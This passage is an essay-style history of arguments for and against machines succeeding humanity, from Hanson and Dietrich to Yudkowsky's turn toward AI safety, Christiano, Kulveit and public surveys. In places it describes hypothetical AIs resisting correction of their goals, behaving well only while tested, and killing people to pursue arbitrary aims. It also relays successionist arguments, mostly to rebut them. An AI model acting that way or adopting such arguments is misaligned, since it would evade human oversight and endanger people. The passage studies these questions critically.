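Hanson made his better argument two years later, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares. He summarised their case roughly as follows. Training a mind tells its makers little about what it will want once it is powerful, so AIs will come to want strange things, will kill people to get them, and will probably contain little joy. Hanson objected that these arguments "prove way too much", because human descendants also change through selection and training. Suppose a small group in the future is still like us, and a much larger and stronger group has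 changed. Nobody now can predict what the larger group will want. By the same reasoning, it will kill the smaller group, so people today should prevent it from existing, a conclusion hardly anyone draws about their own great-grandchildren.

Some people told Hanson that the difference is speed. He replied that culture can also change values quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than how many events beings live through. That may be reasonable for the machines, but if they went through a thousand years of history in a fortnight, the people living alongside them would have no time to adapt or object.

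Human values have also drifted less than they would have to for Hanson's argument to work. After some 2,700 years, readers of the *Iliad* still understand why Priam begs Achilles for his son's body. Birth, childhood and death have helped preserve such feelings, and a machine might experience none of the three. But values have changed a great deal in other ways. A Roman senator would have been appalled by a society without slaves, and few people now wish he could have made his values permanent.

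In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents a debate on this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Hanson suggested that rich societies were returning to some forager values after centuries of living by farmer values. He was confident that descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. Grace didn't mind if people's tastes in food changed, but she wanted them to still have food they liked. When Hanson asked for an example of a change that worried her, she imagined AIs that wanted only profit. He answered that people already want profits. But people also want friends and a good night's sleep, and the AIs in Grace's example don't. Hanson's point about adaptation isn't reassuring either, because Bostrom's unconscious modules would be perfectly adapted to their economy.

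A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* states Hanson's view fairly, then points out that earlier people never endorsed the drift in values. Hanson can reply that they had no way to prevent it, but machines may make it preventable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve a set of values for millions or even billions of years, with copies in many places to guard against accidents. A machine civilisation could therefore keep its values, good or bad, for much longer than people have kept any. If the values were bad, later generations would not drift away from them as the Romans' descendants drifted away from slavery.

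### Dietrich's better machines

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, argued in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that people should build morally better machines and then "exit, stage left". He wanted people to choose deliberately what the machines would inherit from humanity and to leave out the worst of it.

His first reason was the harm people do to other species. "Humans are asteroids," he wrote, citing biologists who thought that up to 20 per cent of species might disappear within thirty years. His second was the harm people do to each other. He argued that evolution explains much of the worst of it, including rape and the abuse of stepchildren, and that education therefore can't cure it. He thought art and science were worth keeping, but that machines could keep them. Engineers, he argued, could work out which algorithms govern the human mind, leave out at least some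 of those responsible for cruelty, and build the best available moral theories into the machines.

The inference from evolution is mistaken. A tendency can have evolved and still depend heavily on how people live. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the late Middle Ages, much too fast for genetic change to be the main cause. And if engineers will understand minds well enough to leave cruelty out of a machine, they may also be able to reduce it in people, as transhumanists hoped to do. Dietrich considered education and replacement but not this. (Documented extinctions so far are also nowhere near a fifth of all species, though the damage is serious.)

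Dietrich spent more time on an objection he called Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. The objection was that Dietrich's machines, though conscious, would receive a scientific view of the world ready-made and would never have believed that thunder was a god's hammer. Without awe, they might produce no art or important science, and just go on improving themselves until they were a race of "serene Buddhas". Dietrich replied that philosophy would prevent this, because failing to explain their own consciousness, or to decide whether morality lies in actions or in their results, would make them wonder.

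That answer is charming and may be right about some minds. But to answer the objection, Dietrich allowed that the machines might fail to feel wonder. If that is possible, they might also fail in ways that philosophy wouldn't fix. He was relying on a design nobody had tested when he proposed that people should go extinct, and he thought the prospects for building it were "moderately good".

### Loyalty and prejudice

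Larry Page's charge of speciesism against Elon Musk has some force. If two beings have the same hopes and feel the same pain, it seems arbitrary to care about only one of them because of what it is made of. Racists also defend their preference for their own kind by calling it natural.

Alexander answered with a story about an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than people and are conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He was sure that even Page would want to stop them if somebody found a clever way to do it. He then asked whether Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Calling that racism would be absurd, because people can defend their lives without thinking they are better than their attackers.

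Self-defence doesn't settle every case, though. The aliens are invaders, whereas AIs would be minds that humans created and that never asked to exist. Loyalty to humans doesn't depend on a threat. A mother can feed her own child before a stranger's without being a bigot, but she may not poison the stranger's child to leave more food for hers. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify refusing to replace them with happier beings, but not tormenting or enslaving conscious machines.

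Successionists also appeal to loyalty. Moravec, Finney and Hanson all asked people to care about machines because the machines would be their offspring. Anyone who argues this way can't also dismiss family feeling as a prejudice when it favours humans, though they can still argue about who belongs to the family. A person may also feel more loyalty to people now alive than to the species. A woman of eighty who hopes that AI will cure her illness might accept some risk to humanity's distant future for her own sake and her husband's, and it would be odd to accuse her of disloyalty to people who may never exist.

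### The people already here

Governments sometimes build a dam that floods a village. Many people accept this if the dam will supply ten times as many homes as it destroys and the villagers get decent new houses. But almost no one would accept drowning the villagers, however many homes the dam supplied. The villagers' right to live doesn't weaken as the benefit to other people grows.

Killing everyone to make room for better minds would be like drowning the villagers. Displacing everyone might be more like building the ordinary dam, but people would need somewhere to go, and the pensioners in Moravec's scenario eventually lost their only planet. Alexander put life, liberty and property ahead of any ranking of species. He thought aliens who wanted to kill humanity would not be as superior as they believed, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't want to use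 force.

Utilitarians can object that rights protect people who exist at the expense of the much larger numbers who could exist. But a person who is killed has a complaint that a being nobody ever creates does not. This reply gives no reason to prevent the childless ending, though, since nobody's rights are violated in it. Someone who thinks that ending would be a tragedy needs another argument, probably about the value of human life continuing.

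More and Minsky had hoped to avoid the problem by having people become the machines. Alexander doubted that this would happen "by default". He observed that surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants one. Pacemakers and cochlear implants are better examples, though they mostly restore what a body has lost. His evidence from chess is more worrying. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of work go the same way, people who merge with machines will still fall behind machines with no human part, and any merger will be for its own sake.

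### Judging minds greater than ours

Hagen's question on SL4 about judging a society that people can't understand counts against successionists too. If people can't tell whether such a society is worthless or valuable, the case for making way for it fails.

One answer to this problem is Finney's point that even ants can predict some of what humans do. In the same post, which he sent to the Extropians list in July 1998 and again on 7 September, he granted that insects probably have no understanding in the human sense, but argued that their instincts contain a working model of the world. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living alongside humans. None of these insects can predict a symphony, but they can predict the human behaviour that matters to them.

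The insects in his examples are the successful ones. Dodos also had a model of the world, but it had formed on an island without large predators, so they didn't fear sailors. Instinct improves over many generations as the animals with bad models die, but humanity may not get a second generation of experience with superintelligence. Unlike insects, people can question a machine before they depend on it, examine how it works, and compare what it says with what it does. But a machine clever enough to recognise a test might behave well only until the test was over.

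Predicting a mind is also easier than judging whether its life is good. Finney's method suits questions about behaviour, such as whether the machines will leave people alone, but not the question of whether they feel anything. People may be able to judge much else without fully understanding the machines. A visitor who speaks no Japanese can tell that the audience at a Tokyo comedy club is having a good time. Alexander thought that machine art might be as far beyond people as *Ulysses* is beyond a caveman and still be art. If people could establish that the machines were conscious, cared about each other and kept finding new things to do, they would know a good deal about the value of that world, even if they couldn't understand its art or humour.

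### A bet at ten to one

Suppose that a human future is worth 1. A machine future would be worth 10 if it went well, and 0 if the machines turned out to be unconscious or spent eternity making paperclips. If the chance of its going well is *p*, its expected value is:

10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*

At a 5 per cent chance, this comes to 0.5, and people should keep the human future. At 10 per cent it comes to 1, and the two futures are equally good choices. At 20 per cent it comes to 2, and the machine future is the better choice. So two people can agree on every value in the calculation and reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the chance is 5 per cent and the other thinks it is 20, and nobody has good enough evidence to show which estimate is closer.

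The values at stake are just as uncertain. At the value de Garis put on an artilect, almost any chance of success would justify the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only for those who die would give the machine future no weight. Zero is also a generous value for failure. If failure meant a world of suffering machines worth −5, the expected value at a 20 per cent chance of success would be 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −2.

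The calculation also assumes that people must choose now. Replacement is permanent, but people who keep the human future can still choose machines later. They could test the machines first and go ahead only if the machines pass. The last column assumes they do this with a test that passes 90 per cent of good machines and 10 per cent of bad ones.

| Chance that the machines are good | Keep the human future | Replace now | Replace only after a perfect test | Replace only after a 90 per cent test |
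|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.54 |

Testing first is the best option in every row, even where immediate replacement is better than keeping the human future. Its advantage is smaller if humanity might destroy itself in the meantime. In the bottom row, waiting for the 90 per cent test is still better if humanity has more than about a 79 per cent chance of surviving the wait. But no such test exists, and even one that accurate would leave a large risk. If the machines had a 20 per cent chance of being good before the test and then passed it, there would still be a 31 per cent chance that they were bad.

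None of these figures includes the people who would die. Counting their deaths as a loss of more than 1 would reverse the result for immediate replacement at 20 per cent, but a successionist could then reverse it again by raising the value of a good machine future from 10 to 100. For this reason, defenders of rights refuse to give those lives a numerical value. They hold that even a 99 per cent chance of a good machine future would not justify killing everyone. They do have to say how much risk builders may impose, since airlines impose a tiny risk on people under their flight paths without asking each of them. But those people also benefit from air travel, and the risk to them is many millions of times smaller than four in five.

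### Successors as insurance

If humanity is going to die out anyway, there is no human future to lose, so even a 5 per cent chance of a good machine future is a gain. Lavazza and Vilaça proposed successors for this situation, as what Erler called an "insurance policy" against disasters such as runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic. They regarded extinction as a tragedy and did not want to bring it about.

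Erler worried that the effort would be better spent on preventing the disaster. He also doubted that the policy would work against a rogue superintelligence, which might take the successors' computers for itself. If the successors were strong enough to stop it, they could presumably have saved humanity as well. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that the rogue machine might itself be an acceptable successor. Erler thought this unlikely, since people would have designed it as a tool, and it might be unconscious and pursuing a badly stated goal. He borrowed an example in which a machine gives everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Still, he accepted that failing to plan for the worst case would be irresponsible.

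Whether machine successors are worth building as insurance against human extinction depends on how much building them raises the risk of extinction. Suppose a human future is worth 1, there is a 1 per cent chance that something other than AI kills everyone, and the successors would then have a 20 per cent chance of creating a future worth 10. Having them adds 0.01 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.02, to the expected value of the future. If building them raises the chance of a worthless extinction by more than two percentage points, it does more harm than good. Keeping them switched off until the last human had died would meet most of the objections about consent, provided that nobody could switch them on early.

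## How rejecting replacement became a premise of AI safety

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky was willing to let a superintelligence end humanity if it judged this to be right. By 2004 he thought that a superintelligence would have good values only if people first worked out how to give it such values, and that careless builders would probably kill everyone. AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI from doing serious harm, grew partly out of this later view. His posts show that he changed his mind in stages. He also described the change in a series of essays in September 2008, but these are recollections and sometimes differ from what he wrote at the time.

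### The institute's first purpose

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which dates the first SL4 message to February of that year. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now describes its original goal on its website as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". This fits what Yudkowsky was writing in 1999. On the same page, MIRI calls for a complete halt to AI development until somebody solves the problem of giving AI the right aims.

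In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky recalled that from 1996 to 2000 he had wanted any superintelligence, as fast as possible and by any method that looked promising, including evolution. He recalled assuming that progress towards it was good "without a hint of danger". His posts from those years were more cautious than this account suggests. In 1998 he warned the Extropians that the Powers might kill him and everyone he loved, and in July 1999 he gave only even odds that they would be benevolent. By October 2000 the institute had also ruled out evolutionary methods.

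Yudkowsky had seen that a superintelligence might wipe people out, but he had no grounds for calling that a failure. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructed his old answer to anyone who warned of this danger. Either wiping people out was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong.

Looking back, he found two mistakes in this reasoning. First, he had treated value as a substance that a meaningless world lacks, so that such a world dropped out of the sum. But the calculation only compares outcomes, and a world in which every outcome is worth 100 gives no more reason to choose one outcome over another than a world in which every outcome is worth 0. Second, he had assumed that an argument able to move any mind must be what people mean by "right". An argument that made every mind that followed it start producing paperclips would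 be remarkably compelling, but nobody would call its conclusion good for that reason.

### A doubt about the people paying

*That Tiny Note of Discord* dates Yudkowsky's first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could answer that respecting their preferences would not be particularly right in a meaningless world. But these people would already have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their preferences, before anyone knew whether life had a meaning. This contradicted his earlier belief that nobody could have a justified objection to building a superintelligence. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably rather live whether or not life had a meaning.

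The doubt concerned the weakest part of his 1999 argument, which gave no weight to people's wishes if nothing was objectively right. He remembered it as a small hole he wanted to patch. He began asking what morality an AI should fall back on if pure reasoning gave it none, which made him think for the first time about how anyone could put a morality into a machine.

An earlier recollection supports the date. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had made a huge "philosophical blunder" about morality at 16 and did not acknowledge a problem until he was 20. He turned 20 in September 1999. He had not fully dropped the old view by September 2000, when he was still telling the Extropians that an AI would throw out its programmers' suggestions if there was an objective morality to replace them.

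### January 2001

On 16 January 2001, Finney defended mind children in reply to a post Fehlinger had written that morning, which was partly about Yudkowsky. Fehlinger had named Yudkowsky as an example of someone who could contemplate horrifying events calmly. According to Fehlinger, Yudkowsky had said "on many occasions" that humanity's ultimate fate did not matter as long as humanity lasted long enough to produce a superintelligence.

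Fehlinger had also heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil present graphs of exponential progress, in which the Great Depression was a small dip that later growth more than offset. He imagined a similar graph drawn some years after machines had exterminated humanity, when the machines might have so much computing capacity that the loss of several billion brains would hardly show. He expected most people to keep distrusting anyone who could look at such a graph with detachment.

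Dale Johnstone, another subscriber, objected that Yudkowsky must have meant human-ness by "humanity", and that Yudkowsky did care about people now living. Yudkowsky thanked him for putting it so well, and said he had changed his positions "quite a bit" and moved his default assumption "from objective morality to Friendly AI". He now thought that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity, which he had previously denied, and accepted that making a superintelligence friendly might take extra effort. He had also brought forward his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008, then seven years away.

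He listed some views that he said had never changed. One was that there was "no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity". Another was that a primary moral reason for the Singularity was to stop the 150,000 deaths a day. This second view does not fit well with his post of March 1999, in which he said he was in a hurry because of the danger that humanity would destroy itself.

Fehlinger replied that evening that he had been paraphrasing from memory, and apologised if he had missed Yudkowsky's latest views. But he had been reading Yudkowsky's articles since 1997, and could have sworn they told rational people to side with the superintelligence in any apparent conflict, because it would know best. Johnstone's reading doesn't fit the 1998 posts, which were about people dying, not just losing some human traits. Fehlinger had remembered the view correctly and was wrong only about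 the date, since Yudkowsky no longer held it in that form by January 2001.

### Friendly AI

In the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, dated 15 June, Yudkowsky (2001) asked for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" even from systems far above the human level. He therefore ruled out any solution that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false. He wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity".

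One of his examples shows how much his view had changed. Somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computing machinery, killing everyone. In 1998 he had allowed that such an outcome might be right. In 2001 he pointed out that the story shocks people because they already know that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He thought that the machine lacked this reaction and that its builders would have to supply it.

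He still wanted to defer to a better mind. He wanted an AI whose philosophy people would trust more than its programmers', and which would do the friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. But the AI also had to match common sense on matters such as "not killing off humans", a condition he had not imposed in 1999. His quick summary of the aim included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" leaves people free to give up their human form, and perhaps their lives.

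The institute also began to include Friendly AI in public descriptions of its work. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed Friendly AI beside seed AI and the Singularity, and reported that the institute was starting to "evangelize" the idea.

He was dismissive about this period in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, recalling that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life was meaningless, and never admitted that he had been wrong. The January post suggests that he had gone further, since a default assumption is more than a contingency plan. But the essay's account of his strategy is convincing. He dropped the idea of an open-source crash programme but still wanted to start writing code as soon as the institute had the money. Because he had changed his beliefs a little at a time, he could find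 a new justification for the old plan at each step.

### Can anyone give goals to a superior?

On the Extropians list in February 2002, a subscriber called Zero Powers argued that nobody could impose friendliness on a mind greater than their own. Zero Powers compared programmers to genes, which gave people a desire for sex that led them to have children. Once people became intelligent, they invented contraception, and they now enjoy sex without having children. Zero Powers expected an AI to disregard its programmers' wishes in the same way.

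Yudkowsky answered on 19 February that people had evolved without knowing what sex was for, and with the ability to argue about morality and choose new moral beliefs. An AI need not have either feature. He feared that unless it was specially designed otherwise, its goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when they were stupid. It would judge any proposed change to its goals by its existing goals, so almost every change would look like a mistake. This was the opposite of what he had believed in 1998, and close to what Bostrom had told him in 1999.

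He also wanted the AI to treat its stated goals as an approximation of what the programmers had been trying to express. That way, it would understand if they said "Oops", and their first attempt wouldn't be preserved forever.

### The reply to Leitl

Leitl resumed his criticism that June. He argued that any AI seed able to take off would by default end all life on Earth, and that Yudkowsky's would do so too if he built one, whatever he intended. Yudkowsky replied on 9 June that humanity faced either a successful Singularity or extinction. Success meant a Friendly AI or any other route to friendly minds above the human level. He counted a hostile self-improving AI as "an extermination". He no longer allowed that such an AI might have seen something people had missed.

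Yudkowsky answered the charge of ownership by saying that programmers should have no privileged position. The AI would learn how they form and revise moral opinions but leave out whatever was peculiar to them. If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, a Friendly AI should listen to Leitl, no matter who had built it. When Leitl said that he trusted no human with such a decision, Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI."

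The reasoning behind the joke is circular, because an AI can recognise that Leitl's argument is better only if its builders have already given it a sound sense of what makes a moral argument good, and Leitl doubted they could do that. Leitl also objected to any single power able to enforce its ethics everywhere, however good those ethics were. Yudkowsky compared such enforcement with the laws of physics. He saw no moral difference between a world in which a gun will not fire at an unwilling victim and one in which the gunman faces prison, but the two differ in at least one way, because people can disobey a bad law.

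Yudkowsky still opposed any attempt to slow AI down. He argued that restrictions would hold back universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He also denied that anyone clever enough to build a seed AI would fail by default. Six years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called unfriendly AI the default case. He expected researchers with "shallow insights" to build a machine whose values would drift as it improved itself, then become permanently fixed once it learned to protect them.

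### "I've been a fool"

Yudkowsky remembered the real break as coming between those two statements. He describes it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, but warns that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the break to late 2002. The June post supports a date after mid-2002, because in it he was still confident that competent builders would probably succeed.

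He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces clever designs without thinking. Then, for a science-fiction story he never finished, he invented a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. It had no mind and did not evolve, but he saw that, like intelligence and natural selection, it was a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called any such process an optimization process.

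This made it harder to think of an AI as somebody who might reconsider. People readily imagine that a being with goals will ask whether they are worthwhile, but nobody expects this of a physical effect. An AI has a model that connects actions to outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes. If its builders change the scoring function, the same machinery will pursue a different outcome, and nothing in it moves the scores towards what is right. He later concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. This is roughly what one would expect of a machine built to gather the means to any end until it finds out which end is right.

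Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to write code and had to say so. A reader's comment under the second essay quotes a message of 9 December 2002 in which he said he would like to see organisations working on "human intelligence enhancement", if anyone would pay at least a hundred million dollars a year. His opponents had wanted something close to this from the start.

### Why the builders now had a problem

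If a superintelligence will find the right values by itself, its builders only need to build it. Safeguards are useless at best, and delay only means that more people die. If it won't, what it does depends on what its builders put into it. They have to get this right beforehand, because a machine that scores outcomes by the wrong function will resist having the function corrected.

The value of haste changes as well. Suppose that extra preparation raises the chance that everyone survives by one percentage point. With the six billion people alive at the time, the expected gain is:

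0.01 × 6,000,000,000 = 60,000,000 lives

At 150,000 deaths a day, 60 million people die in 400 days. So a delay of just over a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a safe outcome by one percentage point, even if the AI would have ended all death on the day it arrived. Under Yudkowsky's earlier view, preparation did not improve that chance, so no delay was worthwhile.

Someone can give up the belief that intelligence brings good values and still favor replacement. De Garis thought artilects might have no sympathy for people, and he still wanted to build them. Rejecting replacement also requires believing that a world run on arbitrary values would be worth little, or that people have a claim not to be killed to make way for it. Yudkowsky came to believe both. In 2004 he gave examples of how a small mistake might produce such a world. An AI trained to make people smile might fill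 the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and one rewarded through a button might fill it with ever larger records of its own reward.

### Keeping humanity in charge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should try to do. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has given him what he asked for but has not helped him. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It should do this for all of humanity together and act where the results agree.

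He wanted to avoid handing the future to his own generation's prejudices, since people a few centuries ago saw nothing wrong with slavery and people now may be making mistakes just as bad. In 1999 he had staked everyone's life on morality being objective. His 2004 proposal allowed for that possibility without depending on it. If some chain of moral reasoning is so clear that every open-minded person must accept it, humanity's extrapolated wishes will include it, though he thought it unlikely that such reasoning existed.

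He favored the plan partly because it would keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". He wrote that "at no point does humanity turn its destiny over to an external god". In 1999 he had asked people to accept a verdict they might never understand. Now he could imagine letting an incomprehensible wish decide, but only if there was a comprehensible reason to do so.

The claim that humanity would be in charge is open to doubt, because nobody would vote. A machine would predict what people would want after growing wiser. If it predicted that their future selves would be horrified by their present choice, it might override that choice, and someone who disagreed could not check the prediction. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to view the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but he thought that any good future would contain things that would horrify people today,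 so a judge might wrongly reject it. He offered the plan tentatively, admitted that the technical problem might be too hard, and wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

### Bostrom's definition, and who may inherit

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), the field's other founding text, defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom included a badly programmed superintelligence among these risks and gave an example much like Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis machine.

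If machines killed everyone and then built a rich and happy civilisation, it would be hard to argue that intelligent life from Earth had ended or lost its potential. Bostrom's paper also has a category called "crunches", in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman. So contented people staying human for the next million years could count as an existential disaster, even though worthy machines killing them might not. Bostrom was not recommending replacement, and killing everyone is wrong for reasons a definition of existential risk need not cover. But someone relying on the definition alone could not say what was wrong with replacing humanity with a good successor.

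Yudkowsky rejected replacement by minds with whatever values they happened to end up with, but not a future in which no biological humans remain.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky in 1998–99 | Yudkowsky by 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| People choose to become posthuman | Welcome | Welcome |
| People choose to remain human | Might not be possible | Should be possible, unless humanity's wiser wishes rule it out |
| A superintelligence kills everyone in pursuit of an arbitrary goal | Unlikely, because it would drop such a goal | The likely result of careless building, and the thing to prevent |
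| A superintelligence ends humanity for reasons nobody can follow | Accept its judgment | Acceptable only if humanity's own extrapolated wishes supported it |

The second row is a weaker guarantee than his 2001 promise that people could opt out. One thing he said might shock people about a good future was that everyone could become an upload "whether they like it or not".

### How far the field shares the premise

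Much AI safety research can be done without any view about humanity's successors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is one of the papers that brought the subject to mainstream machine-learning researchers. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or disable its own sensors to avoid seeing a mess. But nearly all of this research assumes, as Yudkowsky came to believe in 2002, that a more capable machine will not automatically acquire the right aims.

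That assumption is compatible with wanting a successor. In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, asked which AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs that people could reasonably hand the universe to even if those AIs did not do what people wanted. He thought this might be the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. But he rejected the idea that people should be happy with whatever their AI descendants chose to do. He suspected that this idea came from comparing AIs to children, and suggested comparing them to companies instead, because a soft-drinks firm spreading through the galaxy to maximise its profits was as realistic a picture as a family of artificial artists.

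Rejecting replacement by default is much closer to a defining premise of AI safety than rejecting replacement in general, which the field does not require. Christiano could accept a machine heir in principle and still spend his career trying to prevent the kind that people were likely to build by accident.

### The new successionists

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that AI research should aim to create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. WIRED reported in June 2025 on a symposium he held in a San Francisco mansion. Another followed that September, and Vox covered it in May 2026. Faggella wants a successor to be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. He told WIRED that his group favoured, if anything, slowing AI down to get this right. In that respect he is more cautious than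 Moravec was. He leaves open who would decide that a machine was worthy and what would happen to people who disagreed.

In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal called AI figures who are untroubled that machines might replace people "Cheerful Apocalyptics". The name would suit Sutton but not de Garis, who dreaded the war he expected.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tried to explain why such views spread. People who build advanced AI usually know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect, extinction is a frightening one, and most people have learned to associate technology with progress. A belief that makes the builders heroes on the right side of history and promises a good future relieves all these tensions at once. Kulveit expected the pull toward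 such beliefs to be strongest close to the AI companies, and to grow as more capable AI approached. He regarded successionism as one of the less common ways of relieving the tensions. People more often tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good side to build advanced AI first.

One reader replied that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. The reply is fair, since a belief can be true whatever psychological causes led someone to hold it. Kulveit had said from the start that he was not examining whether successionism was true, though he made clear that he thought it false and dangerous, and he put his counter-arguments in an appendix. In one of them he accused successionists of defending the modest claim that some handover might one day be desirable,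 then using it to support the much bolder claim that whatever handover is likely to happen will be good. This is a common mistake, and Christiano's essay avoids it.

The history of the lists only partly supports Kulveit's explanation. Yudkowsky fits it well, since he believed in 1999 that he was doing the most important work in the world, and his theory implied that this work could not be wrong. De Garis fits less well, because he felt the tension more sharply than anyone and never relieved it. Some of Kulveit's own illustrations also fit poorly. For example, he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims in his manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology, nearly the opposite of successionism.

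### The charge of inheritance

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, attack AI safety from the other side. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they treat transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as one family of ideas, named by their initials, and trace it back to twentieth-century eugenics. They think that those who race to build superintelligence and those who warn against it mostly want the same future, in which posthumans spread across space, and disagree about how to reach it safely.

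The early texts support much of this history. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came from the lists, Bostrom counted the failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky expected stars and galaxies to become "our cities". But Gebru and Torres's argument from ancestry has the same weakness as Kulveit's argument from psychology, because an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Many people who now work on AI safety also joined the field from computer science or public policy and have never wanted to leave their bodies. The shared aim matters less to a person living today than the disagreement does, because being free to choose whether to become posthuman is very different from being killed by a machine.

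The critics do identify a gap in what safety researchers promise. A researcher who follows Bostrom's definition may be promising only that something descended from humanity will flourish, not that humans will survive, and most of the public has never heard of this distinction.

### What surveys have asked

Researchers have measured fear of extinction much more often than willingness to accept a successor. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The question did not cover whether the outcome would be bad, so a respondent who welcomed succession could have given the same answer as one who dreaded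 it.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 members of the public in Britain and the United States about human extinction for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most thought that people should prevent it. But most did not think a catastrophe that killed everyone was uniquely bad compared with one that killed nearly everyone, apparently because they were thinking about the deaths rather than the lost future. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good. This suggests that much of the public objects to extinction chiefly because of the people who would die, an objection that would still apply if a good machine civilisation replaced humanity.

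In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark helped found and which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The gap is too wide for wording alone to explain, though the institute chose the wording and "safe and controllable" is an easy phrase to agree with.

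None of these surveys included the question that divided the lists, whether it would be acceptable for humanity to end if the minds that followed were conscious, kind and happy. Kulveit wrote that most people want their children to inherit the future. He is probably right, but he cited no survey, and people's answers might depend a good deal on whether the question described people dying, choosing not to have children, or slowly becoming something else.
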